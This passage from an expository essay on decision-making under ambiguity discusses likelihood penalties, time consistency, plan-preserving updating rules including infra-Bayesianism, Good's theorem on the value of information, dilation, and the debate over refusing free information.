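| Value of a loss of 1 on heads, $\gamma=1$ | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Value of a loss of 100 on heads, $\gamma=\infty$ | 93.8 | 67.9 |
| Value of a loss of 100 on heads, $\gamma=1$ | 96.3 | 67.0 |

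Someone who would receive 1 on heads now values the bet at 0.27 with the first coin and 0.65 with the second, because they use the lower end of each coin's interval. Caution is proportional to the stake when $\gamma=\infty$, but when $\gamma=1$ it is slight for small stakes and severe for large ones.

Cohen's second example has a simple closed form. Suppose there are $N$ independent observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean $\mu$, and the loss is $\beta X$, where $X$ is a further draw and $\beta$ is positive. If $\bar X$ is the sample average, the shortfall is $N(\mu-\bar X)^2/2$. For $\gamma=1$, the worst mean is $\bar X+\beta k/N$ and the value is

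$$\overline{\mathcal E}_x(\beta X)=\beta\bar X+\frac{\beta^2k}{2N}.$$

For $\gamma=\infty$, the value is $\beta\bar X+\beta\sqrt{2k/N}$. Setting $k$ to about 2 gives the upper end of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. With 100 observations, $\beta=10$ and $k=2$, the correction is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Quadrupling the data divides the first correction by four and the second by two.

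Cohen proves that for bounded losses the corrections shrink at the same rates in many other standard families of models. In the limit, the value is the ordinary expected loss under the true model, provided the family contains that model. The method therefore adds no aversion to known risks, so a user who wants such aversion has to include it in the loss.

When $\gamma=1$, unbounded losses can make the value infinite. Cohen (2017), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, finds that this happens in the normal example when the variance $\sigma^2$ is also unknown, however large the sample. A large variance makes the data uninformative about the mean, so a very high mean adds little to the penalty. The gain from raising the mean grows in proportion to $\sigma^2$, while the penalty on the variance grows only with its logarithm.

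With 100 observations whose standard deviation is 1, and $\beta=k=1$, the benefit outweighs the penalty only when the variance exceeds about 106,000. A model with such a large variance is implausible, so Cohen looks instead for a local maximum near the observed variance. In this example, a local maximum exists whenever $N$ is more than $2k\beta$ times the observed standard deviation. For data with heavier tails, Cohen tests whether the sample is large enough to estimate extreme losses by checking whether a local maximum can be used in this way.

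### A reversal whatever the data show

The same normal example shows how time consistency fails. Suppose you have seen one observation $X_1$, will see a second, $X_2$, and face a loss equal to a third draw. With $\gamma=1$, the direct value today is $X_1+k/2$. After the second observation, the value will be $(X_1+X_2)/2+k/4$. Valuing that amount today adds $k/8$ for the uncertainty about $X_2$, so the backward value is $X_1+3k/8$.

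Let $X_1=0$ and $k=2$, so that the direct value is 1. A second plan replaces the third draw with a loss of $X_2/2+0.6$, which you will know once you have seen $X_2$. Today this plan has a value of 0.85, so it looks better. After the second observation, the original plan has a value of $X_2/2+0.5$, which is 0.1 lower than the second plan's whatever $X_2$ is. You would pay 0.1 to switch to the second plan today and then 0.05 to switch back, so you would end up with the original plan and a certain loss of 0.15.

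The likelihood penalty breaks the additive condition because a model that fits perfectly today will probably fit less well tomorrow. The model with mean $X_1$ has no penalty after one observation. The second observation will almost certainly move the best estimate away from $X_1$, so even if this model is true, its average penalty tomorrow is $1/(4k)$. Time consistency requires today's penalty, which is zero, to be at least as large as that average.

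Working backward makes the valuation less cautious here, although it usually makes a valuation more cautious. The usual pattern holds with $\gamma=\infty$ and $k=2$, where the direct value is 2 and the backward value is about 2.4.

Cohen gives several reasons for accepting such reversals. One, which appears only in the preprint, is that the method is for a single decision after all the data have arrived, so there are no later decisions to plan for. This is a good reply to the example above, which needs two decisions, but it doesn't help someone who has to act while the data are still arriving. Cohen returns to a time-consistent valuation of future outcomes for the control problems in *Uncertainty and filtering of hidden Markov models in discrete time* (2016).

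Another reason to give up time consistency is that a time-consistent valuation usually starts from a prescribed penalty, and the data only change the probabilities within each model. With Cohen's method, the data also determine the penalty, so caution decreases as evidence accumulates. A relative-entropy penalty with one reference model is time-consistent for every filtration, but the user has to choose its weight, which need not reflect how accurate the estimates are.

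Cohen also objects to pasting, because it allows different models to apply at different times and so removes the constancy that learning relies on.

### Can a time-consistent decision-maker learn?

The preprint goes further and says that in a time-consistent setting, we typically learn nothing from observations independent of the outcome we care about. The published version omits this claim.

The claim is correct if every model treats the observations as independent of the outcome. Suppose each model gives a coin a fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6. Under each model, the probability of heads on the next toss is the same after a thousand heads as at the start, so updating prior by prior changes nothing. But a Bayesian who was certain of the bias wouldn't learn either. Bayesians learn because they are uncertain about the bias, which makes past tosses informative about future ones. Epstein and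 Schneider's models of learning, which are time-consistent, have the same feature.

Cohen's filtering paper makes the distinction more precise. For the coin with a heads probability of 0.8 or 0.2, if the filter starts with no penalty on any prior, the probability of a fourth head after three heads could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the likelihood penalty with $k=1$ and $\gamma=\infty$, priors that gave three heads too low a probability are excluded. After updating, the remaining priors all give the 0.8 coin a probability of at least 0.97, so the probability of another head is at least 0.78.

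Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test with a cutoff of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, would keep the same priors. A time-consistent decision-maker can therefore learn as much about the next toss as Cohen's can. The two differ when a payoff depends on several tosses. After 20 evenly split tosses, the bet of 100 that the next two will match is worth 50 to Cohen's decision-maker but 31 in adaptive robust control. Time consistency makes the decision-maker too cautious about outcomes that depend on a fixed parameter.

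Cohen shows that, even without time consistency, the filter can update the likelihood penalty after each observation instead of recalculating it from the start. The update subtracts the log-likelihood of the new observation and shifts the result so that the smallest penalty is zero. *Robust Filtering and Propagation of Uncertainty in Hidden Markov Models* (2020) develops a similar method in continuous time. An earlier version for continuous-time filters set the penalty during calibration and did not revise it as new observations arrived.

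### Choosing a rule before or after the data

The conflict can arise even when the decision-maker makes only one decision, after the data arrive, because they could have chosen a rule for using the data beforehand. In what statisticians call ex ante Gamma-minimax, the decision-maker chooses the rule with the best worst case over the original set of priors before seeing the data. In conditional Gamma-minimax, they update each prior on the observed data and then choose the action with the best worst case over the updated priors.

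Lim compares them under partial identification, where even unlimited data would only narrow the quantity of interest to a range. Cohen's likelihood penalty doesn't help within that range because all the models in it fit the data equally well.

A variation on Lim's policy study that drops the zero-average condition shows the difference. The study effect is again −2 or 2 and the target effect is within 1 of it, but the study now gets the sign right 70 per cent of the time. An agency can expand a programme and gain the target effect, cut it and gain the negative of that effect, or leave it alone and gain nothing.

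- Before the data, the worst case for following the study is a target effect of 1 or −1, because the agency then gains least from being right on average. The expected gain is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, so the agency plans to follow the study.
- After a favourable result, the worst case for expanding is an effect of 1 if the study is right and −3 if it is wrong. The expected gain is $0.7-0.9=-0.2$, so the agency leaves the programme alone. By symmetry, it does the same after an unfavourable result.

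This reversal only lets the distribution within each range depend on the data, without adding any priors that the agency had ruled out. Lim accepts this as genuine caution because no data could contradict it.

Even so, the reversal is hard to justify. When the study effect is 2, the worst case requires the target effect to be 1 if the study's estimate has the right sign and 3 if it has the wrong sign. There is no reason to think that a policy's effect in one population depends on sampling error in another.

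Lim's test is still useful for building a set of priors. Suppose an analyst allows every model within some relative entropy of a benchmark. If the limit applies separately to the distribution within each range, the after-data approach adds no priors that the set excluded. If the limit applies to the prior as a whole, the probabilities of the ranges generally change too, and the set fails Lim's test.

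The after-data approach remains popular because it is easier to compute. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) adopts it partly for this reason and partly because it removes the influence of the part of the prior that the data cannot revise. Lim and Park make the approach time-consistent by having the decision-maker anticipate the after-data procedure and choose the best rule according to it. The agency would then plan from the start to leave the programme alone. Lim and Park's sets of beliefs can be confidence regions, so Cohen's likelihood intervals should work too.

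### Minimax regret and learning

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, argue that the maxmin criterion itself can stop people from learning. In their model, someone sees $n$ signals about which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal is correct with the same probability $\pi$, the precision, which could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Under maxmin, the person plans for the worst case, a precision of 1/2, and ignores the signals because they would be pure noise.

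This argument depends on including pure noise in the set of models. If the precision is at least 0.6, someone who bets 100 on the state favoured by most of 100 signals has a worst-case expected payoff of about 98. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the maxmin model of Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii leads to full learning when precision is bounded away from noise in this way.

A likelihood penalty can also rule out pure noise after the signals are observed. With $k=2$ and $\gamma=\infty$, pure noise is still a possible explanation if 60 of 100 signals favour one state, but not if 70 do.

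Che and colleagues replace maxmin with minimax regret, where regret is the squared difference between the person's belief and the belief of someone who knows the precision. The person chooses a rule for turning signals into beliefs that minimises the highest expected regret. Ignoring the data is no longer safe, because it can lead to high regret if the signals were very informative.

With one signal, the best rule gives a probability of 3/4 to the state the signal favours. The right belief is 1/2 if the signal is noise and 1 if it is perfect, so the regret is 1/16 in both cases.

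With many signals, Nature's best strategy is to mix pure noise with a precision of about $\tfrac12+0.8/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for 100 signals and 0.508 for 10,000. More data therefore never eliminates worst-case regret. If the true precision is fixed above 1/2, the person eventually learns the state, but their error shrinks roughly like $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$, whereas the error of someone who knows the precision shrinks exponentially in $n$. When 60 of 100 signals favour one state, the large-sample formula gives that state a probability of about 0.88, while someone who knew that the precision was 0.6 would give it more than 0.999.

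Minimax regret preserves learning here only because the person chooses the rule before seeing the signals. Suppose they minimise regret again after seeing that 60 of 100 signals favour one state. Depending on the signals' precision, the informed belief could be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 1, so reporting 0.75 minimises the highest regret. The same holds for 6,000 signals out of 10,000, or for any other majority short of unanimity. As Che and colleagues point out, the sample size then doesn't affect the highest regret. To benefit from a larger sample, the person has to keep to the original rule and report 0.88, even though minimising regret again would lead them to report 0.75.

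## Keeping the original plan by updating with the plan in view

Some theorists think that keeping to the original rule is right under ambiguity in general, not only for someone who minimises regret. In their view, later preferences should adjust to the plan made at the start, and consequentialism is the principle to give up.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended this view for people who depart from expected utility even when they know the probabilities. Under consequentialism, they should ignore a branch that did not occur. Machina replied that the risk on that branch is still relevant because they have already borne it, and in that sense consumed it.

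His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. If she ignored earlier tosses, she would have to agree to another every time, and would never hand over the treat.

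Machina argues more generally that consequentialism assumes what it is supposed to prove. People who make Ellsberg's choices care how payoffs in different events combine. Requiring them to ignore the other events once one has occurred imposes the separability they rejected at the start.

The updating rule that goes with this argument applies when you planned $g$ and then learn that event $E$ has occurred. You compare two options by assuming that both pay what $g$ would have paid outside $E$, then applying your original ranking. In the three-colour urn, where prior-by-prior updating led from $g$ to $f$, you still count the payoff of 1 on green. So $g$ is still worth 2/3 and $f$ 1/2, and you keep $g$.

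But the resulting preferences are no longer maxmin preferences over red and blue. If an option pays $r$ on red and $b$ on blue, its value after "not green" is

$$\min_{1/6\le x\le 1/2}\Big\{\tfrac r3+bx+\tfrac23-x\Big\},$$

where $x$ is the probability of blue. The worst case is 45 blue balls if $b$ is below 1 and 15 if it is above 1. So it depends on whether blue pays less than green would have paid. For a maxmin decision-maker who considers only red and blue, it could depend only on whether blue pays less than red. A theorist can respond by asking for less consistency or by allowing a wider class of preferences.

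### Updating only some of the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep maxmin but weaken the consistency requirement. Let $B$ be the menu, which includes random mixtures of its options, and let $g$ be the plan chosen from it. They require only that, after $E$ occurs, $g$ is at least as good as every option on the menu that pays the same as $g$ outside $E$. This preserves the chosen plan but not the ranking of the alternatives. Limiting the comparison to options that agree with $g$ outside $E$ is sensible because anyone who spreads a budget over several bets will later wish they had put it all on the winner, and that wish is not inconsistent with the original plan.

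Their most cautious rule has three steps:

1. Find the priors in $C$ under which no option that agrees with $g$ outside $E$ has a higher mean than $g$. Call this set $Q$.
2. Update the priors in $Q$ by Bayes' rule and find the lowest conditional mean of $g$, $v=\min_{R\in Q}E_R[u(g)\mid E]$.
3. Update every prior in $C$ for which the conditional mean of $g$ is at least $v$, and discard the others.

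In the urn, $f$ and $g$ both pay 1 on green, so the first step keeps the priors that make blue at least as likely as red, which are those with 30 to 45 blue balls. The lowest conditional mean of $g$ is 1/2, and the third step adds nothing. The table compares this with a choice between red and blue when green pays nothing.

| Plan before the message | Blue balls in the updated priors | Bet on red after "not green" | Bet on blue after "not green" |
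|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, chosen over $f$ | 30 to 45 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Red, chosen over blue | 15 to 30 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The decision-maker keeps $g$ in the first case and red in the second, which are Ellsberg's typical choices.

To see why the rule works in general, take a prior $R$ in $Q$ that gives $g$ its lowest conditional mean. The rule keeps no prior that gives $g$ a lower one, so $g$'s worst case after the news is its mean under $R$. No alternative that agrees with $g$ outside $E$ has a higher mean under $R$, so none has a higher worst case. This argument requires $Q$ to be nonempty, and it always is. Because the menu and the set of priors are convex, Hanany and Klibanoff can use a separating surface to find a prior that is worst for $g$ at the start and under which $g$ is still the best of the options that agree with it outside $E$.

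With these menus, the decision-maker could use the prior with 30 blue balls in both cases. A single prior no longer works if we add a third option to each menu that pays 0.55 on red and on blue, and the same as the other options on green. Nobody with these priors chooses it at the start, because it is worth 0.625 against 2/3 for $g$, and 0.275 against 1/3 for red. To refuse it after "not green" as well, someone who planned $g$ needs a prior that then gives blue a probability of at least 0.55, while someone who planned red needs one that gives red at least 0.55.

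Sometimes the updated set has to depend on the menu even when the plan is the same. Suppose the best plan pays 2 on red, 1 on blue and 1 on green. If the menu lets the decision-maker exchange payoffs on red and blue one for one, the lowest updated probability of red must be 1/2. If the menu instead lets them exchange 3 units on blue for 2 on red, it must be 0.6. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that is independent of the menu can work for all maxmin preferences, but a rule need not depend on options that are dominated once $E$ has occurred. They also give a rule that depends on the menu but not on which of several equally good plans the decision-maker chose, though in one of their examples this rule removes all the ambiguity.

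The consistency they achieve is limited. Suppose the menu exchanges payoffs on red and blue one for one, ranging from an option that pays 1 on red and 2 on blue to one that pays 3 on red and nothing on blue, with green always paying 1. At the start, the even mixture of these two options is strictly best, worth 4/3 compared with 7/6 for either option alone. After "not green", the mixture and the option that pays 3 on red are both worth 1.5, so the decision-maker is indifferent between keeping the plan and switching to that option. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no maxmin updating rule can always avoid such ties, and that none can preserve the ranking of all the options that agree outside $E$.

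If the original set of priors is rectangular for the message, their most cautious rule updates every prior. The rule therefore agrees with Epstein and Schneider's theory wherever that theory applies, and it also covers messages for which the set is not rectangular.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Erez Marom published algorithms for this kind of updating in 2011. If the menu and the set of priors each have finitely many corner points, linear programming can find $v$. The conditions on the priors are linear, and a change of variables makes the conditional mean linear too.

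### Other kinds of ambiguity aversion

Hanany and Klibanoff later extended the approach from maxmin to nearly all preferences that favour hedging. Under their general test, the plan remains optimal exactly when some probability model meets two conditions. The plan must have the highest mean under that model among the relevant options on the menu, and the model must match the rates at which the person, after the news, would exchange small payoffs in one state for small payoffs in another. The test also extends to minimax regret.

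For smooth ambiguity preferences, Hanany and Klibanoff derive an explicit rule. Bayes' rule would multiply the weight $\mu(P)$ on each model by $P(E)$. Theirs adds a correction:

$$\mu_{E,g}(P)\ \propto\ \mu(P)\,P(E)\,\frac{\phi'(E_P[u(g)])}{\phi'(E_P[u(g)\mid E])}.$$

The slope $\phi'$ is larger where the expected payoff is lower, so models under which the plan does badly get more weight in the person's decisions. The news changes which models those are. The correction cancels the effect of this change on the weights and restores the trade-offs that made $g$ optimal at the start.

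Suppose the urn has either 15 or 45 blue balls, the two cases have equal weight, the prize is 10, and $\phi(x)=-e^{-x}$. The table shows the sure payment that is worth as much as each bet.

| | Weight on 15 blue balls | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 5.66 | 6.67 |
| After "not green", Bayes' rule | 0.38 | 4.43 | 4.20 |
| After "not green", corrected rule | 0.04 | 4.04 | 5.57 |

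Bayes' rule produces the familiar switch to $f$, and the correction prevents it. Hanany and Klibanoff show that, among rules that only reweight Bayes' rule, this is the only one that always prevents such switches. It gives the same result whatever order the information arrives in. It depends only on the plan, not the rest of the menu, because smooth preferences have no kinks.

For multiplier preferences, a large class of consistent update rules applies Bayes' rule to the reference model. This is expected, because multiplier preferences are already time-consistent for every filtration.

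### Carrying the value of lost branches

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, widens the class of preferences instead. They wanted a theory for an artificial agent in a world too complex for any model it could compute, so every exact hypothesis it considers may be false. The agent can still know some properties of the world, which a set of models can represent. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a newer introduction that starts from basic reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

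Kosoy and Appel found that a set of ordinary probability models does not hold enough information for consistent updating. They replace each model with a pair $(m,b)$. The first part, $m$, gives each state a weight, but the weights need not sum to one. The second part, $b$, is the value that the plan earned, under that model, on branches that did not occur. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of a payoff $X$ is

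$$V(X)=\min_{(m,b)}\{m(X)+b\},$$

where $m(X)$ is the weighted sum of the payoffs. At the start, each $m$ is an ordinary prior and $b$ is zero, which gives maxmin. Later, $b$ acts much like a penalty on the model.

When the agent learns $E$ after planning $g$, each pair changes as follows:

$$(m,b)\ \mapsto\ \frac1p\Big(m\mathbf 1_E,\;\; b+m(g\,\mathbf 1_{E^c})-c\Big).$$

Here $m\mathbf 1_E$ keeps only the weights inside $E$, and $m(g\,\mathbf 1_{E^c})$ is the plan's value outside $E$. The constant $c$ is the lowest value of $b+m(g\,\mathbf 1_{E^c})$ over all pairs. Subtracting $c$ makes a payoff of zero worth zero, and dividing by $p$ makes a sure payoff of 1 worth 1.

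In the urn, the plan $g$ pays 1 on green, so the value carried with each prior is based on that prior's probability of green. The lowest probability of green is $c=1/6$, and $p=5/6$. With 15 blue balls, for example, green has probability 1/2, so the carried value is $(1/2-1/6)/(5/6)=0.4$.

| Blue balls | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Carried value $b$ | Bet on red (what is left of $f$) | Bet on blue (what is left of $g$) |
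|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 45 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Lowest value** | | | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

The agent keeps $g$ without discarding any prior. The composition with 15 blue balls no longer counts against $g$, because it also made green likely, and the carried value accounts for that. If green would have paid nothing, every $b$ stays at zero. Red is then worth 2/3 and blue 1/3, so the agent keeps red.

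Consistency follows directly from the formula. Write $X_Eg$ for the option that pays $X$ inside $E$ and $g$ outside it, and $V_E$ for the value after the update. Substituting the new pairs gives

$$V(X_Eg)=c+p\,V_E(X).$$

Since $c$ and $p$ do not depend on $X$, the new ranking of options inside $E$ is the old ranking of the corresponding plans, including strict preferences. This is Machina's rule in a form that the agent can apply repeatedly. Two updates in a row, with the same plan in view, give the same result as a single update on everything learned, so the agent does not need a fixed filtration. If $p$ is zero, nothing the agent does inside $E$ can affect its worst case, and the update is undefined. Gilboa and Schmeidler described this way of updating a ranking in 1993. Kosoy and Appel's main addition was to combine it with the theory of reinforcement learning.

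### Is this honouring sunk costs?

The obvious objection is that payments on green should not matter once the ball is known not to be green. Suppose two people have the same priors and hear the same message, but one had planned $g$ and the other had planned red. If each is then offered a new choice between a bet on red and a bet on blue, under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule the first takes blue and the second takes red. Their choices differ only because of something that can no longer happen, which looks like the sunk cost fallacy.

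The comparison with the diner is partly unfair. A sensible diner would have planned, before ordering, to stop eating if the food was bad. Finishing the meal departs from that plan, and an updating rule that preserves the plan would lead the diner to stop. In the urn example, by contrast, ignoring the lost branch leads away from the best initial plan.

But this reply assumes that the initial valuation should still guide choices after new information arrives. Machina's mother has a reason that still holds after the toss, because her son did have a fair chance. One could even describe the outcome as "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss", which is consistent with consequentialism. There is no such reason in the urn example. Bet $g$ was safe because more green balls meant fewer blue ones. After the person learns "not green", half of that hedge is gone, and it is hard to say what they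 gain by acting as if it were still there.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rules are more exposed to this criticism because they preserve the plan by changing the person's beliefs. After the same message, the rule discards the compositions with few blue balls for one person and those with many for the other, although the message cannot be evidence against both. In the smooth example, the message is only 5/3 times as likely with 45 blue balls as with 15, yet the weight on 15 falls from 0.50 to 0.04. Hanany and Klibanoff suggest that choosing $g$ reveals that the person was already giving the composition with 15 blue balls less weight. They also accept the less flattering description that such rules rationalise earlier choices. The infra-Bayesian update makes the plan's influence more explicit, since it records the lost payoff separately and leaves every prior in place.

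Another objection is that the person has to remember the plan, and perhaps options they never took. Anyone predicting their choices has to know these things too. An infra-Bayesian agent has less to remember because the pairs summarise what it needs from the past. But when it learns that a branch is closed, it must still know what the plan would have yielded there.

Asked why a person should defer to an earlier self, defenders of the infra-Bayesian update answer that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to a subjective prior chosen in the past. This is a fair reply to a Bayesian who justifies Bayes' rule by time consistency, but it is weaker against someone who uses the rule because it seems the right response to evidence, since that reason does not involve plans. The defenders also accept that an earlier self may have reason to trust a later one more than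 itself, for example when the later self has finished a calculation that the earlier one had not.

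## Refusing free information: accept it, or return to a single probability

People who do not defer to their earlier selves can instead protect a plan by avoiding news that would make them drop it.

The three-colour urn from earlier has 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 blue ones. You have to choose between $f$, which pays 1 on red or green, and $g$, which pays 1 on blue or green. Before you choose, someone offers to tell you for free whether the drawn ball is green.

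If you decline the offer, you take $g$, which is worth 2/3. If you accept and the answer is "green", both bets are certain to win. If the answer is "not green", prior-by-prior updating makes $f$ worth 0.4 and $g$ worth 1/3, so you take $f$. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing $f$, which is worth only 1/2 today. You would pay up to $\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$ of the prize to avoid hearing the answer, or 10 dollars if the prize is 60 dollars.

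This assumes that you foresee the switch. A naive person, who doesn't foresee it, can do worse. Suppose they can have $f$ for free, or pay 0.01 for the right to choose between $f$ and $g$ after the message. They pay, planning to choose $g$, but then switch to $f$. Whatever the colour of the ball, they end up 0.01 poorer than if they had taken $f$ at the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example of this kind and call the behaviour irrational, and Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees. The dispute is about people who foresee the switch and refuse the information because of it.

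### Good's theorem

Someone with a single prior would never pay such a fee. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a person who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by making a free observation before choosing. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if every probability is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book.

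For the proof, let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible observations and $u_{ij}$ the utility of option $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Define

$$c_{jk}=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

which is the part of option $j$'s expected utility that comes from cases where the observation is $E_k$.

1. Someone who chooses now must use one option for every observation, so the best they can do is $\max_j\sum_k c_{jk}$.
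2. Someone who observes first can choose a different option after each observation. After $E_k$, Bayes' rule divides every $c_{jk}$ by the probability of $E_k$, which does not change their order. The person therefore picks the option with the largest $c_{jk}$ and expects $\sum_k\max_j c_{jk}$.
3. The second amount is at least as large as the first, because each of its terms is at least as large as the corresponding term for whichever option is best now. It is strictly larger unless one option is best after every possible observation.

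Suppose you are sure that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, and you may bet 1 on any single colour. Without information you win with probability 1/3. If you first learn whether the ball is green, you win for certain when it is and half the time when it is not, so your chance of winning doubles to 2/3.

The theorem has some less obvious premises. The observation must be free in every respect the person cares about, including effort and worry, and making it must not affect the events on which the options depend. The person must also expect to choose later as step 2 describes.

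A maxmin person violates the last of these premises. After learning "not green", they choose the option with the best worst case under the updated priors, which need not be the option that gives the whole plan its best worst case. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules, but notes that this conclusion depends on how one thinks people should handle a sequence of decisions, which is controversial.

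### Dilation

In the urn, one of the two messages at least settles the bet. Sometimes every possible message makes matters less certain. Statisticians call this dilation. An observation dilates an event $A$ if, for every possible result $E_k$,

$$\underline P(A\mid E_k)\ \le\ \underline P(A)\ \le\ \overline P(A)\ \le\ \overline P(A\mid E_k),$$

where $\underline P$ and $\overline P$ are the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. Dilation is strict if the outer inequalities are strict. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision and note that it conflicts with the result of Ramsey and Good.

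For example, someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. A bet pays 100 if the two results match. Whatever the second coin's bias, the chance of a match is one half, so the bet is worth 50. Once the fair coin's result is known, the bet wins only if the second coin lands on the same side. The probability of that is between 0.2 and 0.8 whether the fair coin shows heads or tails, so the bet is now worth 20 in either case.

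If you can exchange the bet for a sure 40, you will keep it while the fair coin is covered and exchange it once you see the coin. You would therefore pay up to 10 to leave the coin covered. This is harder to defend than the urn case because you know in advance that either result would change your mind in the same direction.

A single probability cannot fall after every possible result, because its average over the results equals its present value. The lowest probability in a set can, because a different prior may give the lowest value after each result. Here, a head on the fair coin makes a match more likely if the second coin favours heads and less likely if it favours tails, so the priors disagree about what a head implies for the bet. If every prior treated the event as independent of the observation, looking would leave the range of probabilities unchanged.

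### Planning around your later choices

Siniscalchi thinks a rational person can refuse free information. He says a theorist can fully keep any two of consequentialism, time consistency and unrestricted ambiguity aversion, but not all three. He keeps consequentialism and puts no limit on how averse to ambiguity someone may be, so he has to give up time consistency.

To settle the resulting conflicts, he uses consistent planning, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. You start with the last decision and predict what you will choose, given the preferences you will have by then. You rule out every plan that requires a different choice, then do the same for each earlier decision, working back to the present. Then you pick the plan you like best today from those that remain. In the urn example, hearing the message rules out every plan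 that holds $g$ after "not green".

Economists usually describe this as a game between several selves. Siniscalchi (2011) shows that it also follows from assumptions about how one person ranks whole decision trees. A person may prefer a tree with fewer options, much as a smoker may prefer a house without cigarettes.

Siniscalchi denies that someone who declines to hear about the green ball dislikes information. Hearing the message means you know more when you choose, but also that your preferences after hearing it determine your choice. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 need not like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. We measure attitudes to risk by comparing options that differ only in risk. Siniscalchi argues that we should likewise measure attitudes to information by letting people bind themselves to any plan, with or without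 the message.

Information can then never hurt anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive, because they can still commit to a plan that ignores the message. The message only adds to the plans they can choose from. The table applies this to three sets of options in the urn example and gives the best available plan's value, as assessed at the start.

| Options | No message | Message, with a binding plan | Message, without a binding plan |
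|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ or $g$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $f$ or a bet on blue alone | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A bet on any single colour | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

With $f$ and $g$, the message is useless even to someone who can commit to a plan, because both bets pay the same on green. Siniscalchi criticises Al-Najjar and Weinstein for relying on an example like this, where information does harm and cannot help. His own variation corresponds to the second row. With a binding plan, you could bet on blue after "not green" and take $f$ after "green", which together pay what $g$ pays. Without one, you take $f$ after both messages and lose the benefit of the information.

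In the third row, the message is worth half as much without a binding plan as with one, but it is still worth having. Siniscalchi gives a four-state example in which the inability to commit also reduces the value of information without eliminating it. A person who plans this way will therefore accept a lot of free information.

This is a good answer to the charge that ambiguity-averse people dislike information as such, but a less satisfying defence of paying to avoid information. The commitment protects you from a later self who has the same goals and has only learned something true. To want that protection, you must think your ranking before the message should count for more than your ranking after it. Yet a consequentialist also holds that the later ranking is the right one to act on once the message has arrived.

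If the person kept to the original plan, the conflict would disappear and they would have no reason to refuse the message. Siniscalchi rejects this solution because it makes ambiguity depend on things other than information. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 blue ones, and the person learns that the drawn ball is not green.

- If green would have paid nothing, your best plan was to bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff's most cautious rule then updates every prior, and the odds of red and blue remain ambiguous.
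- If green would have paid 1, betting on blue was one of the best plans. If that was your plan, the same rule keeps only the prior with 30 balls of each colour, and all the ambiguity vanishes.

The message and the urn are the same in both cases. Ellsberg had described ambiguity as depending on how much information people have and how reliable it is, so Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of requiring time consistency.

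### The 2009 exchange

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, instead counted the same behaviour against ambiguity aversion itself. The journal *Economics and Philosophy* published several replies and a rejoinder.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrowed their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained the analysis to them, without adding new facts. For example, people often judge an event to be less likely than one part of it, but they recognise the mistake once someone points it out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect the same reaction from anyone who discovers that they would pay to avoid evidence. A statistician who chose not to look at available data should be embarrassed, they write. They find the behaviour especially odd in this theory because it starts from the premise that people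 lack reliable information, and such people should value it more.

They also reject the comparison with other kinds of commitment. In a game, a commitment can change what an opponent does. A smoker throws away cigarettes because thinking will not remove the craving. The person at the urn has no opponent and no craving. The set of priors is only that person's way of thinking about the urn, and they are free to revise it when they see its consequences.

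Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that so many people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a sensible rule. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet often knows more about the odds than you do or can influence them, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. When there is an opponent, Al-Najjar and Weinstein would use game theory, which can account for what the opponent knows and wants. They think this gives better advice to investors, who should worry about a seller with inside knowledge but not about uncertainty that everyone in the market shares.

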